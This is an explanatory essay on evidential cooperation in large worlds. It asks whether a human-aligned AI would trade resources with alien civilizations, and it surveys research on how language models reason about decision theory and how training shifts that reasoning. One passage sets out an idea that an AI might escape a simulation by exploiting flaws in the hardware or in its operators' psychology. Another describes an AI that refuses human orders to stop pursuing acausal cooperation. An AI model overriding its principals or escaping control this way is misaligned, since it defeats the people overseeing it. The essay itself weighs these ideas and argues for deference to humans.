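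An AI that acts for all humans can coordinate their interests itself, so even without ECL, its galaxy would contain more of what humans value in common and less of what is particular to each person. ECL would extend this coordination to other civilizations, where values that all humans share may still be unusual. Forethought describes a spectrum of goods, from copies of oneself, to societies that share one's culture, to societies of human-like minds, to whatever is objectively best, if anything is.

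The AI might stop partway along this spectrum. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist in a world of 10 billion people, 1 billion of whom share his nationalism. He values a benefit to himself at 1, the same benefit to his nation at 0.01 and the universal good at 0.0001. Cooperating with fellow nationalists is worth 1 billion × 0.01, or 10 million, while cooperating with everyone is worth 10 billion × 0.0001, or 1 million. If humans favored human-like beings to the same degree, and one civilization in ten shared that preference, the AI would fill its galaxy with human-like societies.

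### What the crystal-lovers would get

An AI that wanted to benefit cooperating civilizations in general might make no crystals for the crystal-lovers. Suppose one cooperating civilization in a million values a star's worth of crystals at 1,000, while half of all cooperating civilizations value a star's worth of happy lives at 1. On average, a star used for crystals is worth 0.001 to each civilization, and a star used for happy lives is worth 0.5, or 500 times as much, so the AI would choose the happy lives. If the crystal-lovers also cared somewhat about happiness, they would still gain, because civilizations everywhere would be producing it.

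Oesterheld similarly argues that idiosyncratic concerns as a whole keep their weight in a compromise, but each gets only a tiny part of it, and one action can rarely satisfy many of them. He adds that many idiosyncratic values have about as many opponents as supporters. Some people love Marxism or the United States and others hate them, so it isn't clear that a compromise would favor promoting either.

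He also gives reasons for doubt. An agent who values only crystals loses out if everyone shifts to shared goods. People can also share a wish to preserve other cultures' traditions, which would protect local values, although he thinks this wish is usually weak. For example, most people in Western countries would probably favor abolishing bullfighting, even though it is part of Spain's heritage.

### When the budget would stay the same

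A large multiplier means that an AI achieves more with each unit of resources it devotes to consensus goods, but not every agent would respond by devoting more to them. Forethought notes that people rarely give a much larger share of their income when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought. They behave as if they had set aside a fixed share for doing good.

Suppose someone's utility is *x*<sup>0.9</sup> × *g*<sup>0.1</sup>, where *x* is her spending on idiosyncratic goods and *g* is her spending on consensus goods. She maximizes this by spending 90 percent on idiosyncratic goods and 10 percent on consensus goods. If every dollar of *g* now brings a million dollars' worth of consensus goods, her utility becomes *x*<sup>0.9</sup> × (1,000,000*g*)<sup>0.1</sup>, which is about four times as high however she divides her money, so the best split is still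 90 to 10. If human values work like this, an AI that served them would keep the same split after accepting ECL, although it might choose different consensus goods.

Forethought thinks that values without diminishing returns will probably matter more in the long run. After superintelligent AI arrives, people may be rich enough to quickly satisfy every desire that has a limit, and would then spend most of their wealth on desires that have none. If the total amount of good in the universe is vast compared with what one agent can affect, even a value with diminishing returns will be almost linear in that agent's contributions. However, Forethought is very uncertain about what people will want by then.

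The split would also stay the same if civilizations had no values in common, because there would be no consensus good to put resources toward, or if they all had exactly the same values, because they would already be putting all their resources toward what they share.

### Leaving space to aliens

If humans don't settle a galaxy, aliens might. This affects how many resources an AI should devote to reaching distant galaxies first and how bad human extinction would be.

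Finnveden estimates that aliens would never reach about one third of the space that humans could reach first. So even if humans cared about alien values as much as their own, settling space would keep a third of its value. He also thinks intelligent life is fairly likely to evolve again on Earth if humans go extinct, because intelligence has increased quickly in recent evolution compared with the time Earth has left. If the chance that it doesn't evolve again is only one in three, the share of space that would stay empty falls to 1/3 × 1/3, or roughly 10 percent.

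Suppose a share *s* of the space humans could settle would otherwise stay empty, and humans give weight *w* to the values of whoever would settle the rest. Human settlement then keeps *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *w*) of the value it would have if humans cared only about their own values.

| Weight on the other settlers' values | Intelligence never re-evolves on Earth | Intelligence has a two in three chance of re-evolving |
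|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 70% | 60% |
| 1 | 33% | 11% |

The last row shows Finnveden's upper limit, at which preventing extinction from causes other than AI would be worth about a tenth as much as before. He would be surprised if ECL justified a weight above one half, and he doubts that it makes preventing such extinctions less than half as useful. His estimate of one third is old and assumes that the value of controlling space grows roughly in proportion to its size.

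*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* notes that researchers have made some progress on estimating how common intelligent life is but have hardly begun to compare how much value different civilizations would create. If most aliens would fill their galaxies with something humans find worthless, and would do nothing for human values in return, these figures give too much weight to alien values.

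An AI already spreading through space might have to decide whether to race aliens to a galaxy. Suppose it could get there just before them by burning extra fuel, and the galaxy would be worth 1 to whoever got it. Without cooperation, the AI should race as long as the fuel is worth less than 1. If it gives the aliens' values a weight of 0.45, winning gains only 0.55, so it should let them have the galaxy if the fuel is worth more than that. If it declines to race, that is evidence that distant aliens also leave space to their neighbors, some of whom may share human values.

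### Meeting aliens

Aliens who reach the same galaxy as the AI can bargain with it directly. Finnveden lists such meetings as one situation where evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) should make us care more about how AIs treat other civilizations. He writes mainly about misaligned AIs, which people might try to keep from being spiteful or unwilling to compromise. Giving the same weight to alien values could also make a human-aligned AI less aggressive.

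For example, suppose the galaxy is worth 10, an even split gives each side 5, and a war would leave each side with 3. The AI can accept the even split or demand 6 and risk a war. If it cares only about human values, it does better by demanding 6 when the chance of war is below one third. At exactly one third, the expected value of the demand is 6 − 3 × 1/3 = 5, the same as the even split.

With a weight of 0.45 on the aliens' values, the even split is worth 5 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.25 to the AI. Getting 6 is worth 6 + 0.45 × 4 = 7.8, and war is worth 3 + 0.45 × 3 = 4.35. The AI should now demand more only if the chance of war is below about 16 percent, because it gains less from a unit taken from the aliens and loses more from a war that hurts them both.

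If the AI learned that nobody else in the universe shared its neighbors' values or cared about their welfare, it would still bargain, but it would need to give those values a different weight.

### Suffering

Humans may want very specific things from a good future, but suffering alone may be enough to make a future bad. Finnveden cites a post in which Yudkowsky says he would prefer that beings not feel pain, but that the kind of happiness he values highly is more complicated. If many people and aliens have values like these, far more civilizations may share our aversion to suffering than share our idea of a wonderful world.

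Under ECL, this would make preventing suffering more valuable relative to creating good things. ECL weights each aim by the number of agents who share it, adjusted for their power, times our average influence on them. In Finnveden's example, ten times as many agents share our conception of suffering as share our conception of a good future, but we correlate half as much with the first group as with the second. Preventing suffering would then be worth 10 × 1/2 = 5 times as much as before, relative to creating good things.

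He says he has thought less about this than about his other suggestions, and the number ten is only an illustration. Aliens might also share a simple liking for pleasure, in which case the difference would be smaller.

A galaxy run by a human-aligned AI might contain little suffering anyway, so the extra weight would matter mainly where the AI had a reason to allow suffering. For example, if the AI simulated whole planets to learn what evolved aliens value, the simulated animals might suffer as animals on Earth do. The extra weight would give the AI a stronger reason to use another method, even a less accurate one.

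### Fighting less over whose values win

People who agree that an AI should act on human values may still fight over which ones. Finnveden thinks ECL gives them some reason to fight less, at least over universe-wide values.

Suppose a supporter of faction A can use a unit of effort either to take a unit of influence from faction B or to carry out a project worth half a unit to each faction. If she considers only her own planet, she should take the influence. But if supporters of B on other planets face the same choice, her choice is also evidence about theirs. Let *a* be her total acausal influence on A's supporters and *b* her total acausal influence on B's. Fighting for influence is worth *a* − *b* to her, because A gains where its own supporters fight and loses where B's do. The shared project is worth (*a* + *b*)/2, so she should choose it if *b* is more than a third of *a*.

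Finnveden doesn't think acausal cooperation matters much in practice today. Competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, isn't mainly about which universe-wide values should prevail. His views on these contests depend mostly on which side is more likely to cause a catastrophe, or to help create a society that is impartial and good at philosophy. But someone devoted to spreading one moral theory would have a reason to put less effort into spreading it and more into aims that rival theories share.

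### Trading this universe for a larger one

Wei Dai has suggested that an AI might even give up resources in our universe to gain influence in much larger ones. Dai's *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014) starts from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's proposal for handling moral uncertainty. Each moral theory a person finds plausible gets votes in an imaginary parliament, and the theories can trade votes.

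Suppose total utilitarians and followers of another moral theory don't yet know whether they are in a small universe with 1 unit of resources or a large one with 1,000, and think both equally likely. Each group controls half the resources in either universe. The utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The other group's values have diminishing returns, so losing 1 percent of the large universe would hardly matter to them. The two groups could agree that the utilitarians give up their half of the small universe in return for that 1 percent. The utilitarians would lose 0.5 units if the universe is small and gain 10 if it is large.

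If the universe then turns out to be the small one, the utilitarians get nothing. Our universe may well be small by this standard, since some possible universes could support vastly more computation. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai says that a total utilitarian might therefore behave as if she had already made such a deal and given up her share. This is another form of updatelessness, and Dai acknowledges that a utilitarian may not accept it.

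He suggests instead that a superintelligent AI use part of this universe's resources to look for larger universes that its decisions could affect. Some of them might contain simulations of ours. The AI could try to escape the simulation by finding a flaw in the computer running it or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or the simulators might let it out because they are kind or want company. The AI might affect other universes even if it isn't in a simulation, because superintelligent beings there might be able to work out what it would decide without simulating it.

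Dai isn't sure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging. He also worries that it would be easy to make a philosophical mistake. An AI might miscalculate the expected value or fail to work out how human values apply to the strange things in another universe, and no experiment would reveal the error. Such a mistake could lead an AI to trade away most of a galaxy at a real loss.

### Shared goods that humans would not want

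If ECL makes agents spend most of their resources on consensus goods, how much each agent cares about those goods matters less, and what the goods are matters more. Forethought gives sadism and nothingness as examples of bad or worthless things that agents might agree to promote. A coalition might also use its resources to punish wrongdoers excessively, or leave huge regions of space as nature preserves. Someone who thinks such preserves have no value would prefer that the agents had not cooperated and had spent the resources on their own pleasures, which have at least some value.

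A human-aligned AI might follow a compromise utility function because it expects to gain overall, even if the most popular item in the compromise is something humans don't care about. It would have no reason to join a coalition that offered only goods worthless to humans. Forethought suggests that civilizations capable of ECL may tend to value survival, growth and knowledge, because these help with almost any goal. A galaxy full of large, well-informed civilizations of this kind could contain nothing that humans consider good.

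Agreement on Earth is weak evidence that civilizations share deeper values. *Convergence and Compromise*, another Forethought article, points out that people with very different worldviews all want health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for many purposes. Once everyone has them, people may disagree about what to use them for. One commenter on *Moral public goods*, the Paul Christiano post that named the idea, doubts that people who give to the poor value a world without poverty for its own sake. The commenter would expect people with that value to try harder to coordinate, and suspects that givers mostly want to be seen as good, if only by themselves. Another commenter replies that public goods of this kind need a state that can force people to pay, so the lack of voluntary coordination is weak evidence that givers don't hold that value.

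Forethought doesn't expect bad consensus goods to outweigh good ones, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. It is less confident about agents who care mainly about preventing bad outcomes, since a group with shared aims may also be easier to threaten. It sees one advantage in cooperating with aliens. If only humans coordinate, they might fill the universe with happy human-like minds even if other kinds of minds could be far happier with the same resources. A coalition of very different species would be less likely to make that mistake.

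## Whether a human-aligned AI would reason this way

Even if the case for helping the crystal-lovers is sound, a human-aligned AI might never act on it. Three routes could lead it to make crystals:

1. Its makers write the compromise with aliens into its goals.
2. Its makers give it only human goals, and it concludes from its decision theory that cooperation serves them.
3. Humans study the question, perhaps for a long time and with the AI's help, and the AI carries out what they decide.

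### Who works out the compromise

An AI's developers could write the compromise into its goals without listing alien values themselves. Oesterheld suggests that they could tell the AI to find the agents in its model of the world who cooperate on these grounds, extract their goals and combine them. He thinks this would be about as hard to specify as doing the same for humans. He tentatively guesses that cooperators would be easier to pick out than humans because they could be described more briefly.

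The drawback is that the AI would then pursue alien values for their own sake, and would have no reason to stop if the theory behind the compromise turned out to be wrong. Oesterheld says this would be much worse than giving the AI human values.

Oesterheld sees several advantages in letting the AI work out the compromise. It could correct its makers' mistakes about the terms, and if it discovered that no other agents existed, it could stop spending resources on them. To work out the compromise, the AI would need universe-wide goals, a way to infer the existence of places it can't observe, and a decision theory that takes correlations into account. Oesterheld thinks the decision theory is the easiest of these to influence. Makers may not be able to specify it as a rule, since it may result from how they design the AI. They would then have to learn which designs lead to which decision theories.

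| Route | If cooperation doesn't work | If cooperation works |
|---|---|---|
| Makers write it into the goals | The AI gives resources away for nothing and has no reason to stop | Humans gain if the makers got the terms right |
| The AI derives it | The AI may waste resources until it finds the mistake | Humans gain if the AI's decision theory supports cooperation |
| Humans decide after reflection | Humans lose only what they choose to give | Humans gain if they come to accept the argument |

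Oesterheld argues that the goals makers give their AIs matter even if all AIs end up pursuing the same compromise, because those goals determine what the compromise contains. Suppose *m* equally powerful civilizations cooperate. Each determines 1/*m* of the goal that all *m* AIs pursue, so its total influence is *m* × 1/*m*, or one AI, the same as without cooperation. Makers who ended up with a paperclip AI would therefore lose as much influence as they would without cooperation, and they would also miss out on the gains from cooperation.

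### Value porosity and the cosmic host

In 2014, Nick Bostrom suggested value porosity as one option for makers who aren't sure they can give an AI human values. Oesterheld calls a utility function "porous" if it lends itself especially well to compromise, so that other value systems gain as much as possible from dealing with the AI. For example, an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would demand a lot in return for each of its stars, while one that wanted just one paperclip sculpture in each distant galaxy might give up most of its stars for very little. Oesterheld treats porous values as a backup, because makers who could give the AI their own values would rather do that.

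Bostrom hoped that other civilizations would also build AIs open to trade, and he suggested that building one ourselves might make this more likely. This is the basic idea of ECL, and he described it three years before Oesterheld's paper.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom gives a broader reason for an AI to consider the wishes of others. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever powerful beings set the norms at the largest scale, which might be advanced alien civilizations or, if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it. He argues that we may have both moral and prudential reasons to build an AI that respects their norms, and that insisting on human norms everywhere could be arrogant. This argument doesn't depend on correlated decisions, but the AI would still have to guess what unknown beings want.

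### Why greater intelligence might not settle it

A superintelligent AI might not find the right decision theory on its own, because an AI that starts out with causal decision theory would also use that theory to judge whether to switch to another.

An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would sometimes decide to become more cooperative. Oesterheld imagines a woman who follows CDT and cares only about her own money. A completely trustworthy being tells her that it will copy her tonight, and that tomorrow she and her copies will be the twenty players in the donation game, with payoffs a thousand times the usual size. If she does nothing, all twenty will defect and get $5,000 each. If she hypnotizes herself into cooperating before she is copied, the copies will inherit the change and she will get $38,000. Under CDT she should do this, because her commitment causes theirs.

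She could also cover all future cases with a single commitment to do whatever she would have committed to tonight. She would then cooperate with any copy of her made from tomorrow on, but she would still defect against a copy made yesterday, because nothing she does tonight can affect it.

An AI that follows CDT would reason that changing itself has no effect on distant aliens, just as it has none on yesterday's copy, however closely their reasoning resembles its own. It would therefore see no benefit in becoming the kind of AI that makes crystals for the aliens. Oesterheld notes a partial exception under the many-worlds interpretation, where a commitment affects all the branches that later split off from the present one. This could lead the AI to cooperate with later versions of itself, but it wouldn't help the crystal-lovers.

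No experiment could change the AI's mind about decision theory. If someone cooperates with an exact copy of herself in a prisoner's dilemma and wins money, a causal decision theorist can reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that defecting would have won more. The two sides disagree about what would have happened if she had chosen differently, which nobody can observe.

Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen argue in their Manifund proposal that an AI that follows CDT and can influence its successors will want them to follow something like CDT, and that AIs with other decision theories will want to preserve theirs too. An AI that was unsure of its theory might still cooperate as a hedge, as the Evidentialist's Wager recommends, so the problem is worst for an AI that is certain of its theory.

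### What language models say

Today's language models are a long way from an AI that controls a galaxy, but researchers can test how their decision-making changes with capability and training.

In 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about how similar agents behave. The current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research organization Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test capability, such as knowing what EDT or CDT would recommend, and have correct answers. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answer. A model can therefore fully understand both theories and favor either one.

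According to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, the original 2024 paper found that models that did better on the capability questions and on tests of general ability were more likely to take one box. By June 2025, every model in an informal test took one box. The post retested models that were current in early 2026 and found that they take one box and also smoke in the smoking lesion case. Functional decision theory recommends both choices.

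*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the capability questions correctly in August 2026. The link between capability and attitudes has also persisted. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models had attitudes more favorable to EDT. The correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models but about 0.55 among OpenAI's, so the attitudes may depend partly on how each company trains its models.

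It is less clear which theory the models are moving towards. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about the model, says that Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked directly. In the comments, one of the dataset's creators explains that EDT and functional decision theory agree on almost all of the questions, so the trend could be towards either. In a separate 2026 test, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. This matters because functional decision theory clearly supports helping aliens only if they reason very much as we do.

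Some attitude questions also measure other things. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her code will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This counts as a causal answer, though a model that favored EDT could also answer no on the grounds that the assistant had no duty to warn her.

### What language models do

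A model's views on decision theory may not match its behavior. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent. They collected ten responses for each setting. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises from 0 to 100 percent |
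|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, and reaches always at 60 to 80 percent similarity |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70 percent when similarity is 80 percent, then falls to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves throughout and cooperates slightly more as similarity rises |

The researchers also had another AI model classify the reasons the players gave in writing. Maximizing one's own payoff was an important reason throughout, and superrational arguments became more common as similarity increased, appearing in up to 96 percent of cases. The players rarely mentioned the total welfare of both sides. So at least some of today's models cooperate for the kind of reason ECL relies on, rather than out of kindness.

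Kundu and colleagues propose a formal model of this reasoning. Suppose everyone follows the same strategy, and a player who considers switching expects each of the others to make the same switch with probability *b*. The strategy is stable if no player would gain by switching. When *b* is 0, this is the usual Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the players are like exact copies and choose whatever is best for all of them. In the donation game with twenty players, universal cooperation is stable if *b* is at least 5/38, the same 13 percent threshold as before.

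By this standard, cooperation in the donation game gets easier as more players join. Yet Kundu and colleagues found it very hard to get models to cooperate in a game with more than two players. ECL involves far more agents, so we may learn little about how an AI would treat distant civilizations from its success in cooperating with a single similar opponent.

The models also judged similarity poorly. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were only random noise. When models read another model's reasoning and rated the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it high. An AI with this habit might greatly overestimate how many aliens decide as it does.

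### How training can change a model's decision theory

A company could push its models towards CDT without meaning to. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experimenters used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earns a high score. The model faced prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, with these payoffs:

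| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 1 / 1 | −1 / 2 |
| Model defects | 2 / −1 | 0 / 0 |

The model attempted each problem sixteen times. The experimenters scored each attempt by its average payoff against the other fifteen, and rewarded it for scoring above the group's average.

Suppose twelve attempts cooperate and four defect. Each cooperator meets eleven other cooperators and four defectors, so it averages (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. Each defector meets twelve cooperators and three defectors, so it averages 24/15, or 1.6. The group's average is 0.75. Since defectors score above that average and cooperators score below it, training makes defection more likely, even though a group that always cooperated would average 1 and a group that always defected would average 0.

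After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory when asked directly. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. In twenty trials before training, Kimi never said that cooperating with a copy was irrational. After training, it said so in eighteen out of twenty.

The experimenters chose a setup that would make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies will train their products on games like these, and the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more realistic settings. Other training might also easily reverse the effect. But the experiment does show that rewards can change a model's opinions about decision theory even when nobody intended them to.

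### Trying to influence the outcome

Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld want to keep AIs from following CDT by accident. They argue that this is urgent because early AIs might entrench whichever theory they start with. Most reinforcement learning with several agents leads to behavior like CDT's, and traditional game theory assumes CDT. Companies might even deliberately train AIs to follow CDT because it makes them easier to control. Early AIs could also influence what people believe about decision theory, since most people know little about it and will find it easier to ask a chatbot than an expert.

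Their plans include writing training data, system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) and guidelines for the people who rate models' answers. They also see everyday uses for this kind of reasoning. For example, before recommending something, a model could consider what would happen if every copy of it gave its users the same advice.

The project received $80,050 in donations, according to Nguyen's account on Manifund. The team hopes to use AI assistants for its own research, so it later focused on conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which it developed with Anthropic, combines DTBench's capability questions with tests of how well models judge arguments and how consistent their opinions are. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and Cooper and colleagues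 estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91.

These results weaken one part of the case for urgency. According to the proposal, AI systems were bad at reasoning about decision theory and would probably remain worse at it than at persuasion or prediction. A model that gets 98 percent of the capability questions right understands the standard theories well. However, the models still score well below the maximum when judging philosophical arguments, and choosing between decision theories depends more on that skill than on knowing what each theory recommends.

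Thomas Larsen, a funder, was unsure whether progress would help, and thought the subject so difficult that the team might make none. One risk of success is that an AI that took acausal reasoning seriously would be easier to threaten.

Wei Dai also doubts that people should choose an AI's decision theory. He thinks we are unlikely to solve the field's many open problems in time to trust our own theory with decisions as important as whether to cooperate with aliens. He would rather make AIs good at philosophy and let them solve decision theory before they act on it. Nguyen has agreed with much of this, and the team's shift towards conceptual reasoning fits Dai's proposal. But the proposal works only if an AI that is good at philosophy can recognize a flaw in the theory it started with. If an AI that follows CDT would see no reason to abandon it, its makers need to influence which theory it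 starts with.

Finnveden thinks it is very important that humanity eventually understands these topics, but he would leave most questions about what to do to the future. He makes exceptions for mistakes that people couldn't undo, such as binding themselves too early in a commitment race or learning facts that remove their influence. He suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent. This may conflict with training models to reason well about acausal cooperation, but it needn't conflict with training them in philosophy more generally.

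CLR doesn't say why ECL isn't among its current priorities, so its position isn't evidence that its researchers have rejected the argument.

### Whether humans would have to agree

Oesterheld doubts that anyone could persuade most people to give an AI goals that include alien values. But an AI with human goals might reason from them that it should cooperate with aliens, and it could then do so without persuading anyone. If it began turning stars into crystals to satisfy alien values, and refused to stop when the humans it serves told it to, it is unclear whether it would still be acting on those humans' values.

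Whether a human-aligned AI would cooperate acausally with alien civilizations when some people object depends partly on why they object. Some people may not care what happens across the wider universe, and the AI has no reason to trade away resources on their behalf. If only a tenth of humanity did care, the AI could limit cooperation to the tenth of the galaxy that it managed for those people.

Other people may care about distant places but think that acausal cooperation doesn't work. They want the same things as the AI but disagree with it about how to get them. A trustee can settle a lawsuit without asking the child whose money she manages, but a lawyer has to let her client decide whether to settle, even if she is sure he is making a mistake.

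An AI has good reasons to act more like the lawyer than the trustee. The child can eventually check the accounts to see whether the trustee did well, but nobody will ever see what the crystal-lovers did in return. Humans would also find it hard to distinguish an AI that made crystals for humans' benefit from a misaligned AI that wanted crystals. If they accepted acausal cooperation as an excuse for ignoring their instructions, a misaligned AI could use the same excuse.

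But deferring to humans could also be a mistake. If acausal cooperation works, an AI that defers to people who reject the idea has evidence that AIs elsewhere also defer to skeptical makers, so it should expect less help for human values. Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld also warn that other agents could repeatedly take resources from an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT), which might leave it "effectively unaligned" despite its human goals. People who insisted on CDT could lose much of what they wanted their AI to protect.

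The problem remains even if human values are defined as what people would want after reflection. Reflection might change people's views on decision theory, so the AI would have to predict whether they would come to accept acausal cooperation. That prediction would be uncertain, since philosophers have thought about Newcomb's problem for more than half a century and still disagree. It would also be the AI's own judgment, and people might reasonably want to make the decision themselves.

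The AI could set aside the stars it wanted to use for crystals and wait for humans to decide. The two sides don't have to act at the same time, because neither can observe the other. If the AI followed EDT, it would have to avoid learning too much about the crystal-lovers while it waited. Apart from that, waiting would use up very little, since a thousand years is about a ten-millionth of the lifetime of a star like the Sun.
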